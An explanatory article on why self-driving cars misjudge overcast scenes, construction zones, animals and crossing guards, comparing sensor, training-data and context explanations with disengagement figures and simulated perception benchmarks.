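# Why self-driving cars misjudge overcast scenes, construction zones, animals and crossing guards

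## How a self-driving car perceives the road, and the list of scenes said to defeat it

In a self-driving car, software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. It relies on cameras, radar and often lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing its own laser pulses. Google began testing such cars in 2009, and its project later became the company Waymo. By 2022, Waymo and Cruise, which General Motors controlled, were carrying passengers in a few American cities without a human driver. That October, Max Chafkin wrote in *Bloomberg Businessweek* that the industry had little to show for about $100 billion of investment.

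Jalopnik's *$100 Billion And 10 Years Of Development Later* reprinted a short passage from Chafkin's article that brought the complaints together. Chafkin wrote that robo-taxis operated in only a handful of places in the Sun Belt "because they still can't handle weather patterns ...". He said the best of them also struggled with construction, animals, traffic cones, crossing guards and left turns across oncoming traffic.

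Chafkin's "Partly Cloudy", the caption on a forecast icon, is a quip about companies staying in the Sun Belt, where it seldom rains or snows. The passage gives no example of a car confused by a grey sky, so it isn't evidence either way on whether flat, overcast light causes errors. That is still a fair question, but it needs its own test. He meant the other items literally, but The Week's *Are self-driving cars still an impossible dream?* changed the crossing guards to "pedestrian crossings" when it summarised the list. That is a different problem, because a company can record a painted crossing in advance, while a crossing guard is a person whose instructions override the markings.

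### One object, from sensor to steering

Waymo set out the workings of its cars in *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2017), its first public safety report. Suppose that a crossing guard steps off the kerb a hundred metres ahead, holding up a stop sign, while the traffic light for the car's own lane shows green. (The guard is invented; the stages are Waymo's.)

Lidar pulses bounce off the guard and return as a small cloud of points, each with a distance. Radar adds speed, and it keeps working in rain, fog and snow because its waves travel around raindrops. Only the cameras record colour, so the computer relies on them for the lettering on the sign and the orange of the vest. Waymo said its cameras helped identify construction zones, school buses and the flashing lights of emergency vehicles, and that the full set of sensors had a range of up to 300 metres.

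Perception is the part of the software that turns these readings into objects, road surface and free space. It first has to detect that something is there. It can miss an object because too few laser points land on it, because a dark coat barely contrasts with a dark road, or because a parked van blocks the view. It can also report an object that does not exist, and a car that brakes hard for a puff of exhaust is a hazard to whoever is behind it.

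Classification comes next, when the software assigns the object to a category. It is likely to label the guard a "pedestrian", which is true but nearly useless because it leaves out the authority that goes with the vest and the sign. Tracking then links the detections from one instant to the next into a single moving object, which is how the software estimates speed, heading and acceleration. If a bus passes between the car and the guard, the track can break, and the software may then treat the guard as a new person of unknown speed.

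The software uses the track to forecast several paths the person might take. The forecasts depend on how it has labelled the person. Waymo noted, for example, that pedestrians move more slowly than cyclists but can change direction more suddenly. Deborah Hersman, the company's chief safety officer, listed the inputs as "speed, trajectory and road context" in a blog post that Smart Cities Dive summarised. A crossing guard walks to the middle of the road and stays there instead of continuing to the far kerb, so a forecast built for ordinary pedestrians will be wrong within a few seconds.

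Bryan Salesky, who ran the self-driving company Argo AI, told The New York Times Upfront that his engineers could already detect and identify the objects on a street, and that the hard part was anticipating what those objects would do next. He had a product to defend, and his remark does not quite cover the crossing guard. The car has to predict where the guard will walk and also work out what the guard wants it to do.

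The planner then chooses the car's path and speed using the output of perception and prediction. Even if every earlier stage succeeds, the planner can still set the wrong priorities, for instance by ranking the green light above the raised sign. In Waymo's own example of good planning, construction has closed a lane. The software perceives the closure, predicts that a cyclist in that lane will move over, and slows the car early to leave room.

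An error at one stage carries into the later ones. If the software treats a guard who means to stand in the lane as a pedestrian about to clear it, the planner will produce the wrong plan and has no independent way to detect the mistake. A missed object, a wrong label, a wrong forecast and a wrong priority would all look the same to a parent on the pavement, because in each case the car rolls past the guard. This is one reason people who have read the same incident reports disagree about the causes. Some newer systems train a single neural network across several of these stages, which makes the stages harder to separate, but the four errors remain a workable way to sort what went wrong.

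Waymo also described independent backup collision-avoidance systems that scan the road immediately ahead and behind, and slow or stop the car if the main system fails to respond to something in its path. These are a sensible defence against a missed pedestrian, but they help much less when the car gets its priorities wrong, because a car that turns into an empty closed lane may have nothing solid in front of it until it reaches the roadworks.

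### The stored map

Before Waymo carries passengers in a new area, its mapping team drives the streets with the same kinds of sensors as its self-driving cars and builds a three-dimensional map of lanes, kerbs, crosswalks, traffic lights and stop signs. The software locates the car by matching live sensor readings to this map instead of relying on GPS. Most of the live processing can then go to moving objects.

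The map shows the road as it was on the day of the survey. Waymo said in 2017 that its software compares live readings with the map and that, where the two disagree, the car can take another route and alert the operations centre so that the rest of the fleet avoids the spot. The company's example was a collision that closes an intersection, which is the easy case because the car only has to go elsewhere. The alert helps later cars only if the first one notices the change.

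Construction is often harder because the road stays open with a different layout. Cones may shift a lane sideways across the old markings, or send traffic onto the side the map marks as oncoming. The software then has to rank conflicting descriptions of the same road. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, warns in its current traffic control manual that driving automation systems can misread old lane markings that a crew has not fully removed, or the scars they leave, and position the vehicle wrongly. There, the stored map and the leftover paint agree, but both are out of date, and only the cones and temporary signs show where traffic should now go.

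### Limits, remote staff and the two kinds of automation

Each company sets operating limits for its self-driving cars, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which a system is meant to drive. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. No company has claimed that its cars can drive everywhere. The *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, issued in September 2016 by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked manufacturers to define their systems' limits. A car outside its limits should move to a "minimal risk condition", usually a safe stop, preferably out of the traffic lane.

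Waymo said in 2017 that its cars could drive in light to moderate rain, day or night, and that in a sudden snowstorm they would stop and wait for conditions to improve. This was a company describing its own design, but if the description was accurate, the "Partly Cloudy" line, taken literally, was already too harsh five years before Chafkin wrote it. Keeping the cars out of snow is cautious, but it also means the public has seen very little of how they would fail in it.

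Construction zones, animals and crossing guards are harder to exclude than snow, which can be forecast. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses self-driving tests, was still revising its testing rules in January 2026. *Order to Adopt* (California DMV, 2026), the text of those rules, allows a company to make its limits depend on whether certain road or traffic features are present, so a company could in principle exclude roadworks. But unless someone has told the car about the roadworks in advance, it has to recognise them to know that it has left its limits, and its ability to do that is in doubt.

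Operating limits also differ from domain shift, which is a difference between the scenes a model was trained on and those it encounters in use. People write down the operating limits, but they may not notice a domain shift. A car can be on an approved street at an approved hour and still encounter a type of barrier, uniform or light that was rare in its training images.

When a driverless car gets stuck, it can call for remote assistance from staff who answer its queries or suggest a path. California's DMV distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers. A remote assistant gives information or advice, or revises the car's goals, but does not drive. A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time, including braking and steering. Waymo's 2017 account fits the assistant's role, since its cars could query the operations centre about road conditions but always remained responsible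 for the driving.

All of this concerns driverless systems, in which software does all the driving within set limits and no human is expected to take over. Driver assistance is software that steers, brakes or accelerates while a human supervises or stays ready to drive. The engineering body SAE International sorts automation into numbered levels, and driverless systems begin at Level 4. At Level 2, the human must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the human may stop watching but must take back control on request. Level 3 therefore belongs with driver assistance when explaining failures, although NHTSA's policy grouped it with the higher levels.

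Waymo tested a Level 3 system on freeways in 2012 and abandoned it after test drivers came to trust it too much and stopped watching the road closely enough to take over safely. According to NHTSA, nobody can ensure that a Level 2 system is robust, even in the conditions it was meant for, without an engaged and vigilant driver. When a car using driver assistance crashes in a construction zone, both the driver and the system have therefore usually failed, and the crash is weak evidence of how a driverless system would have performed. Chafkin's article blurred the distinction between the two kinds of system. It grouped a Waymo car that couldn't handle a traffic cone and several Cruise cars that blocked an intersection with a Tesla that drove slowly into the tail of a private jet, even though Tesla sold only driver assistance in 2022.

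### What engineers had listed by 2017

The problem scenes in the 2022 article were all already known. California requires companies that test on its roads to report disengagements, which occur when a test driver takes over from the software. The first reports covered October 2014 to November 2015. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, published a total of 2,704 disengagements among seven companies, of which Google reported 341 in 424,331 miles. Google listed construction zones among the causes in its filing.

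That is about one disengagement every 1,240 miles. The parts maker Bosch reported 625 in 935 miles, or one every mile and a half. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* reviewed the next year's reports, in which Waymo had 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles, or one every 5,100 miles or so. The improvement is probably real, but its size is hard to judge because companies choose which streets they test on, and some drivers take over only because they suspect a problem. The totals are even less informative about construction zones because they omit how many the cars drove through without trouble.

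In February, on the day California published the second set of reports, Waymo (2017) announced in a post that it had taught its cars to handle some of the most complex driving tasks, such as driving through construction zones, and that they could cope with horses crossing their path. Nine years later, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways for driving into construction zones.

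Regulators had meanwhile started to define what a self-driving car should be able to do. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2015), a December 2015 draft of the state's rules, defined a "behavioral competency" as the ability to operate in all the driving situations a car may meet on public roads. The car could satisfy this requirement either by performing a manoeuvre or by requiring the operator to take control, but the second option is unavailable in a car with no operator.

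NHTSA's 2016 policy listed 28 example competencies, adapted from work by California PATH, a research programme at the University of California, Berkeley. Six of them deal with work zones, people directing traffic or temporary changes to the road. The agency defined a competency in terms of the traffic conditions a car "will regularly encounter", so it treated a flagger with a stop sign as part of ordinary driving. The policy was non-binding guidance, and NHTSA soon replaced it with *A Vision for Safety*. Waymo still reprinted all 28 competencies in its October 2017 report and added 19 of its own.

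| Complaint in 2022 | NHTSA, 2016 | Waymo's additions, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | No competency; companies should state weather in their operating limits | Respond to unanticipated weather or lighting beyond the vehicle's capability, such as a rainstorm |
| Construction | Work zones; workers with slow/stop signs; temporary traffic control devices; detours | Unexpected road closures; faded or missing markings |
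| Animals | Named in the text on detecting objects, absent from the 28 | Detect and respond to animals |
| Crossing guards | Not named; police, construction workers, citizens after a crash, and people directing traffic generally | None |

Each entry on such a list describes what a car should do. Waymo wrote that it tested a wide range of scenarios for each of the 47 entries, but its appendix gives no pass rates, so an outsider could not tell in 2017 how well the cars handled animals, for example. The Los Angeles Times (2017) quoted the company's account of tests at a 91-acre site in California's Central Valley, where it had people jump out of canvas bags or portable toilets and threw stacks of paper in front of the sensors.

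The weather entry covers conditions outside the car's capability, so a car could meet it by detecting the rainstorm and stopping safely rather than driving through it. Neither list mentions overcast skies or crossing guards, although "people directing traffic in unplanned or planned events" presumably includes guards who work outside the same school every morning.

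## Three explanations for the failures

Engineers, executives and critics have offered three reasons why a self-driving car might miss an object or rank a green light above a raised sign. The sensors may have picked up too little, the training data may have contained too few scenes of that kind, or the software may have recognised everything in view but misjudged what it meant. A company that settles on the wrong reason will choose the wrong repair. For example, adding another laser to the roof won't help if the network's training data contained no crossing guards.

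### A neutral vocabulary

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing on the car has broken. Engineers call this subject "safety of the intended functionality". *A Survey on an Emerging Safety Challenge for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from conventional safety work. A cracked camera lens is a conventional fault, but ISO 21448 covers an intact camera that cannot cope with low sun.

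*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, a 2024 paper by Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the parts maker Bosch, describes the standard's chain of cause and effect. A *triggering condition* in the scene activates a *functional insufficiency*, which is a weakness already present in some part of the system. That part then produces a wrong or missing result, called an *output insufficiency*, which may lead the car to behave hazardously.

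In one example, a car approaches a road sign that requires it to stop, but its network was not trained on signs of that type. The unfamiliar sign is the triggering condition. The network's weakness is that it has learned nothing about such signs, its output insufficiency is the failure to recognise this one, and the hazard is that the car drives on. If the network misclassifies the sign as a different one that also requires stopping, the car still stops and the weakness stays hidden.

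Abrecht and colleagues also point out that very different triggering conditions can produce the same wrong output and need different remedies. For example, a car might drive past a construction flagger holding up a stop sign because low sun washed out the lettering, because the flagger wore clothing missing from the network's training data, or because the software detected a person, a pole and a sign but treated the sign as a permanent one. Each explanation places the insufficiency in a different part of the system.

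### Weak sensors, and the dispute over cameras

Srikanth Thirumalai, who is in charge of Waymo's onboard software, gave the sensor explanation in a sentence to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026): "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much". His reasoning has a formal counterpart in information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let X be the scene, Y the sensor readings and Z whatever the software concludes. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

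I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Software can waste information that the sensors collected, but it cannot create any. If a pedestrian's dark coat leaves no trace in the pixels, no later stage can recover it from them.

Waymo responds by adding sensors that fail under different conditions. Waymo (2026) wrote in February that the new 17-megapixel cameras in its sixth-generation equipment can pick out detail in deep shadow while headlights shine straight into them, and that built-in cleaning systems deal with rain, grime and ice. The company still uses lidar and radar. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works on unlit roads, and Waymo says it redesigned the unit to penetrate heavy spray from other vehicles on freeways.

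Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) states that "Cameras are incredible, but they aren't enough", and offers those miles as proof. But Waymo's driverless cars carried all three kinds of sensor, so their record cannot show how the same cars would have done with cameras alone. Thirumalai gave Axios a better comparison. He said that in training its models, Waymo found visibility far better with the three sensors together than after removing one or more, but he gave no figures. Axios also noted that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour a company with its head start.

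Tesla's engineers can accept the inequality and still reject lidar, because they believe the pixels already contain enough information. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), a talk he gave as head of the company's AI team, Ashok Elluswamy said of self-driving, "It's actually not a sensor problem. It's an AI problem." He said engineers turned to lidar around 2008 because the software of the time was too weak to extract the information cameras recorded. The disagreement is therefore about how much of what a driver needs to know remains in eight video streams.

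His main argument, which Tesla has used for years, is that people drive with their eyes. In *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Miller recounts the company's "Autonomy Day" in 2019, when Elon Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" and Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI, told the audience that they had driven there without "shooting lasers" out of their eyes. Karpathy added that road signs, signals and markings all exist for human vision. His point about signs is a good one for construction zones and crossing guards, where much of the message is in colour and lettering. The argument from human eyesight is weaker, because eight cameras and a present-day network may not be able to do with reflected light what a human eye and brain can. Even a sensible human driver slows down when the sun is in her face.

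Earlier cameras lost information that the software needed. Miller describes two Mercedes sedans that the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns automated in the 1990s. One drove itself for 95% of a 1,600-kilometre trip in 1995. Its cameras worked only in black and white, so the software could not tell the yellow lines of a construction zone from the white ones they replaced. Only a colour camera, not more training, would have fixed this. The example supports the sensor explanation, but not the case for lidar.

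Musk has gone further and argued that extra sensors do harm. In a 2025 post that Electrek (2025) reprinted, he blamed "sensor contention" and asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He said this was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways, but Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on Phoenix highways since 2024.

For estimates of distance, Musk's question has a textbook answer. Engineers weight each sensor by its reliability. If two sensors have independent errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the best weighted average has a variance of

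1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

which is smaller than either sensor's own. With typical errors of 3 metres for a camera and 1.5 metres for a radar, the combined error is about 1.3 metres. But suppose radar reports a stationary object and the cameras show an open road. There is nothing to average. The software must either brake for what may be nothing or drive on into what may be something, and here Musk has identified a real difficulty. Dropping the radar removes the disagreement without revealing which sensor was right.

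Tesla dropped radar from its American-built Model 3 and Model Y in 2021. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* called the decision controversial because it left the cars without a second kind of sensor, and Electrek says some Tesla engineers tried to talk Musk out of it. Miller points to two fatal Florida crashes that critics often cite, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas on Autopilot hit the sides of white trailers against a bright sky. The crashes show that those cars had a dangerous weakness, but they are a poor test of cameras alone, because both cars still carried radar and Autopilot is only driver assistance.

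The dispute is also about cost. Miller estimates that in 2019 a Waymo car might have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers, compared with perhaps $2,000 for Tesla's additions. Cheaper cars make possible a larger fleet, which records more unusual scenes, so part of Tesla's case against lidar is that leaving it out helps the company collect more data.

### Missing training examples

Engineers train a neural network by adjusting its internal weights to reduce its average error over a set of examples, (1/n) Σ Lᵢ, where n is the number of examples and Lᵢ is the loss, or error, on each one. Abrecht and colleagues note that the usual loss functions give every example equal weight. If crossing guards appear in one image out of 100,000, a network can get every guard wrong and still have an excellent average score. Safety engineers instead weigh a situation by multiplying how often it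 arises by how bad the result could be. Developers can bring training closer to that by giving severe cases more weight or by showing them to the network more often than they occur on the road, but both methods require examples of those cases.

The examples are hard to get because of what engineers call the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together turn up regularly. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, compares the task to estimating lottery payouts from a million tickets. The sample would probably not include the grand prize, the payout that matters most.

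As an invented example, suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd scene, and a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles on average. After 200 million miles, a fleet would have met each kind twice on average, but by chance a fraction e⁻² of the kinds (about 13.5%, or some 1,350) would not have come up at all. The fleet would then meet one of these unseen kinds about every 74,000 miles, or 13 to 14 times a week if its cars drive a million miles a week. The real tail of rare scenes may be shorter or much longer.

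Developers who favour the data explanation think the challenge is largely to find the useful data, since their fleets already record far more than they can use. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, was optimistic in Tech Brew's *Hyundai-backed AV company Motional gets back on the road* (2026). If the traffic lights look different in the next city, she said, "You just collect some data, train the model", and the car can drive there safely. Tech Brew reported that she also said at the CES trade show in January that less than 1% of the driving data from Motional's fleet is helpful.

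Motional built a tool called Omnitag to find that 1%, which Ho (2025) explains in *Technical Speaking*. Large pretrained models convert recorded video, sound and lidar into lists of numbers, with similar moments getting similar numbers. An engineer looking for flaggers, for example, picks a handful of recordings that show them and some that do not. A small model learns the difference from those examples and tags matching moments across the stored drives. The older method needed an expert to write a rule for each kind of scene and missed anything the rules did not cover.

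Tesla searches on a larger scale. Elluswamy said its customers' cars could produce 500 years of driving data every day, nearly all of it boring, so the company picks out interesting moments, such as a school bus or a crossing fire engine, before collecting any data. Miller recounts that in 2019 Karpathy described how Tesla finds where the system performs badly, collects similar scenes from the fleet, retrains on them and sends the new network back to the cars. Waymo has a similar process, which it calls a "data flywheel".

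Major's figure shows that ordinary driving is repetitive, but not that the useful 1% includes the scenes that cause trouble, or that training on them fixes the problem. Still, some clear cases support the explanation. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had difficulty detecting people in bright yellow clothing, which road crews wear so that drivers will notice them. This was apparently because its developers had not trained it on rain or construction zones.

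Missing data does not explain everything a network fails to learn, however. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic-sign detector as an example. A Chinese sign is outside the operating limits of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is within those limits, but the network may not learn it because only a few training images show it. The network may also fail to learn a sign because of how engineers tuned the training, in which case adding more images may help little.

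Koopman blurs this distinction. He defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and holds that when a car without an equipment defect makes a mistake, it has by definition met one. Under that definition, nobody could show the data explanation to be wrong. A narrower version that can be tested is that a company can remove the error by adding as many examples as it could feasibly collect.

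### Missing context

Koopman also illustrates the context explanation with two scenes that each contain a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any good training set includes. In the first, a person rests a hand on the pole of a permanent stop sign. The car should stop, wait for the person to let go and cross, and then drive on. In the second, a construction worker holds a portable pole with the same sign on it. The car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Even if a detector labelled all three objects correctly in both scenes, the car could still set off into oncoming traffic in the second.

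The difference is whether the pole is fixed in the ground. Koopman lists other clues, such as bright clothing, visible roadworks, the type of pole and whether it stands on the road surface, but none is reliable alone. The roadworks, for example, may be round a corner. A detailed map would help, since it should show a permanent sign but not a portable one, though he warns that maps can be wrong or missing. Precise lidar might also help by showing where the pole meets the ground. In this example, better sensors and a better grasp of context partly substitute for each other.

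School crossings raise the same difficulty. A guard's stop paddle means stay stopped only when it is raised, not when it hangs at the guard's side. The stop sign on a school bus applies only when it is extended. Koopman asks how a car should interpret a large stop sign printed on a student's T-shirt.

He attributes all of these failures to missing data, because the training data lacked the particular combination of clues. That is true, but there are too many combinations to collect them all. Five yes-or-no clues give 32 combinations, and 20 give more than a million. A company can collect thousands of pictures of flaggers and still be far from a complete set, so the software will eventually have to interpret a combination that wasn't in its training data.

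Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, thinks cars need to reason about situations they haven't seen before. He told Tech Brew that the industry had been playing Pokémon, trying to collect every odd case in advance, and that this fails "because the long tail is so darn long". A 16-year-old with six hours of driver's education can handle unfamiliar situations because she can reason about them. Olson considers human behaviour harder for the software than strange objects. He says general-purpose vision software does "a pretty good job" with a man carrying a disco ball down the street. Olson's fleet is much smaller than Waymo's, so he has a commercial interest in arguing that reasoning can make up for having driven fewer miles. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has no fleet, made a similar argument years earlier. His *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t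 earned their stripes* quotes an old interview in which he said that people fall back on common sense where data are scarce.

Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who now directs the autonomy and robotics centre at George Mason University, is more pessimistic. She blames the learning method itself. In an interview for Marketplace's *Self-driving cars might never be able to drive themselves*, she accepted that a network shown a million images of stop signs will learn what a stop sign is, but said this isn't real learning. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) lists the cars' reliability problems as hallucinations, poor handling of uncertainty, hidden failure modes and planning failures. If she is right, more data makes more scenes familiar to the car but doesn't make it any more reliable in unfamiliar ones.

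Her more recent statement of the case, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), is less convincing. She compares the networks in vehicles to chatbots, which can give different answers to the same question. Chatbots do this largely because their designers have them choose words partly at random. A trained object detector normally gives the same output for the same image. It is unpredictable because no two images of a street are the same, and a small difference can change the output. She also reports that, in a couple of hundred test-track runs, one system could not reliably detect an inflatable pedestrian at 40 miles per hour. But that was a driver-assistance system, and missing the dummy was a failure to detect an object, not a failure to understand context.

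Companies that disagree about lidar have conceded part of the context argument. Thirumalai told Axios that even the largest AI models still hallucinate, a complaint Cummings also makes from the other side of the debate. Waymo now uses a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text together, to interpret scenes such as a police officer's hand signals after a collision. The model passes hints to the driving software but does not steer, because Waymo found such models too slow for real-time control and poor at judging space. Elluswamy described Tesla's network reasoning in words that a road was closed and that a detour sign meant the car had to turn left. He too said that producing so much text while driving would be difficult. The chip maker Nvidia is developing a set of models called Alpamayo. According to The Conversation, such systems are meant to reason through rare cases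 instead of following ever more hand-written rules.

Elluswamy, however, disagreed that context calls for a separate reasoning stage. He showed a clip of a Tesla waiting for chickens, including a straggler, to cross a road, and another of a car backing up and driving around geese that were standing still. He said the cue was the movement of the birds' legs, and that nobody would sensibly build a "chicken leg detector". A single network that runs from pixels to steering can pick up such cues without anyone naming them, but it can also pick up the wrong ones. By his estimate, the network must reduce about two billion units of input to two numbers, steering and acceleration, and it can easily learn to rely on a coincidence. Because the company chose the clips, they can't show how often that happens.

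### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations lead to different expectations for each of the scenes in the 2022 complaint.

| Scene | If the sensors are too weak | If training examples are missing | If context is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast sky | Little trouble by day; errors rise at dusk and after dark, most of all in camera-only cars | Errors in cars trained mainly in sunshine, which fade after training on grey days | No effect |
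| Construction zone | Errors at night, in spray or at long range | Errors with unfamiliar barriers and layouts, fewer after training on similar sites | The car detects the cones and enters the closed lane anyway |
| Animals | Small, dark animals missed at night | Dogs handled well, seldom-met species badly, in any light | The car detects the animal but misjudges what it will do |
| Crossing guard | Guard or sign missed in low sun or at a distance | Unfamiliar uniforms and signs missed | The car treats the guard as an ordinary pedestrian, or obeys the green light |

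Overcast skies offer the cleanest comparison because a grey sky does not change what anything on the street means, which leaves sensors and data as possible explanations. Hodge and colleagues would call this a covariate shift, a form of domain shift in which the mix of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x), the correct label for a given input, stays the same. Their example is a model trained on daytime images and used at night. An overcast noon is far brighter than a street after dark, so a good camera should have enough light, and any errors specific to cloud would suggest a problem with the training data.

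For the other scenes, the results of targeted training are the most informative evidence. Suppose a company's cars mishandle flaggers, so it collects several thousand examples in Phoenix, retrains the network and tests it on new flaggers in Atlanta. If the network only lacked data, the failures should mostly disappear in Atlanta too. If the software lacks context, it should improve on arrangements like those in the training data but still fail when familiar elements appear in a new combination, such as a flagger standing next to a permanent stop sign. If the sensors recorded too little, retraining should barely help, but a car with better sensors should handle the same scene.

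Such results can mislead in both directions. Retraining may teach a network to use a faint signal it had been ignoring, which is what Tesla expects, so an improvement does not prove that the sensors were good enough for worse conditions. Retraining can also fail for reasons unrelated to context. Koopman cites the unsuccessful attempt to train Waymo's cars on Austin's school buses, and suspects that a network trained end to end, from sensor input to driving commands, is hard to correct once it has learned a wrong behavior. He calls this speculation, and it does not fit Waymo well, because the company told Axios it had tried pure end-to-end systems and found them not safe enough.

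A single scene may also fit all three explanations. Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and nearly drove between them. He slowed because something seemed odd, then noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash too thin for him to see. If a driverless car had snagged the leash, one engineer could have blamed the sensors for missing the cable, another the lack of leashed dogs in the training set, and a third the software's failure to infer the leash from the dog's stance.

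The car's logs could often narrow down the possible explanations, because they can show whether the software detected the dog, what label it assigned and what path it predicted for the animal. Outsiders usually have only a video of what the car did.

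## Overcast skies, dusk and darkness

Light is the one part of the 2022 complaint that researchers can vary while keeping the rest of the street the same. In a simulator, they can send the same car down the same road at noon, under cloud and after dark, and count what its perception software misses each time. Such a test can separate five conditions that people often conflate when arguing about self-driving cars: overcast daylight, dusk and dawn, night, glare, and rain or fog. These conditions affect a camera quite differently, and overcast daylight is by far the mildest.

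### What each kind of light does to a camera

A camera pixel counts photons while the shutter is open. Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel collects N of them on average, its count varies by about √N from frame to frame. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore N/√N, or √N, and a hundredfold loss of light reduces it by a factor of ten. The electronics also add a little noise, which matters mainly when N is small.

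A road receives about 100,000 lux in direct sun, perhaps 10,000 under thick cloud at noon, a few hundred in the minutes around sunset, and about 10 from street lamps. If a camera needs an exposure of 0.2 milliseconds in full sun to collect 10,000 photons in a mid-grey pixel, it can collect the same number under cloud by keeping the shutter open for 2 milliseconds, so the noise doesn't change. A car doing 65 mph moves 6 centimetres in that time, so the blur is slight.

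At night the same camera would need a two-second exposure to collect 10,000 photons per pixel. If its designers cap the exposure at 20 milliseconds to limit blur, the pixel collects 100 photons and its signal-to-noise ratio drops from 100 to 10. A dark coat that reflects a tenth as much light yields about 10 photons and a ratio of about 3. If the road behind it is nearly as dark, the difference between the two is too small to distinguish from noise. Headlights help, but their light weakens with the square of the distance.

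Engineers often define contrast as (L₁ − L₀)/L₀, where L₁ is the brightness of the object and L₀ is that of its background. A longer exposure multiplies both by the same factor, so it doesn't change the contrast. Cloud can increase or decrease contrast. On a sunny day, a child in the shade of a van may be ten times darker than the sunlit road beside her, and the hard edges of shadows can look like kerbs or lane markings. Cloud spreads the light over the whole sky, which brightens the shade, softens those edges and hides the sun's disc. But sunlight also gives a car a bright side, a dark side and a shadow underneath. Without these, a grey car on grey concrete may differ in brightness from its background by only a few per cent.

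Glare is an excess of light in one part of the picture. A pixel can hold only so much charge, and once full it outputs the same maximum value whatever is in front of it. Light scattered inside the lens or by dirt on the glass also adds brightness Lᵥ across the whole image, which cuts the contrast between an object of brightness L₁ and its background of brightness L₀ to (L₁ − L₀)/(L₀ + Lᵥ). If the object is half as bright as its background and the added brightness is four times that of the background, a contrast of 50% shrinks to 10%. A shorter exposure preserves detail in bright areas but leaves dark ones underexposed, so modern cameras combine several exposures. Dusk and dawn are difficult because the frame contains both a bright, low sky and a dark road, and the right exposure changes by the minute.

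Fog droplets scatter away some of the light travelling from an object to the camera, and scatter other light into the camera. Contrast at distance d falls roughly as e^(−3.9d/V), where V is the visibility a weather station would report. With 200 metres of visibility, an object keeps 73% of its contrast at 16 metres and 19% at 85 metres. A longer exposure doesn't restore contrast, because it brightens the fog as much as the object. Rain also reduces contrast, though less than fog does, and it leaves drops on the lens and a wet road that reflects lamps.

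Lidar emits its own light, so sunlight is only background noise to it. A narrow colour filter blocks most of that noise, and lidar tends to work slightly better at night. Fog does weaken it, because each pulse has to cross the fog twice. In the same 200-metre visibility, only about 4% of the light survives the trip to an object 85 metres away and back. Automotive radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times larger than a fog droplet, and neither fog nor sunshine affects it much, but its picture is coarse. The dispute over camera-only cars is thus mostly about night, glare and fog, and overcast daylight offers little support to either side.

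### What cloud costs in simulation and in photographs

The clearest measurements of how cloud affects perception come from *SHIFT*, a synthetic dataset of about 2.5 million frames that Sun, Segu and colleagues generated with the driving simulator CARLA. One of its weather settings is "overcast". The researchers trained a standard model for each of several perception tasks on clear daytime scenes only, then tested it in other conditions.

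Four of those tasks appear below. The detection score, mean average precision (mAP), rises when a model finds more objects and falls when it raises more false alarms. The score for labelling every pixel, mIoU, measures how well the predicted areas overlap the true ones. The tracking score, MOTA, falls with misses, false alarms and swapped identities. A higher number is better for these three scores, while a lower number is better for depth error.

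| Condition, per Sun and colleagues | Detection (Faster R-CNN, mAP) | Pixel labels (DRN-D, mIoU) | Tracking (QDTrack, MOTA) | Depth error (AdaBins, SILog) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 46.9 | 83.6 | 56.2 | 9.6 |
| Partly cloudy | 47.4 | 79.3 | 53.4 | 10.0 |
| Overcast | 41.1 | 79.4 | 46.2 | 8.9 |
| Rain | 41.3 | 54.6 | 41.9 | 10.3 |
| Dawn or dusk | 37.3 | 60.8 | 44.7 | 19.7 |
| Fog | 21.0 | 62.4 | 25.0 | 12.0 |
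| Night | 15.4 | 42.8 | 16.5 | 27.9 |

The detector scored highest in Chafkin's "Partly Cloudy" condition, by half a point. Full overcast lowered its score by 5.8 points, or 12%, while dawn and dusk lowered it by 20%, fog by 55% and night by 67%. Tracking performance fell 18% under cloud, so I would not call the simulated penalty trivial.

Depth estimates improved slightly under overcast skies, possibly because hard shadows disappear. Sun and colleagues say that instance segmentation, which outlines each object separately, also improved, but their table shows it falling from 39.3 to 34.0.

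Every model was trained only on clear daytime scenes, so each loss comes from both weak camera images and missing training examples. The missing examples probably account for most of the 12% loss at an overcast noon, while both causes contribute at night.

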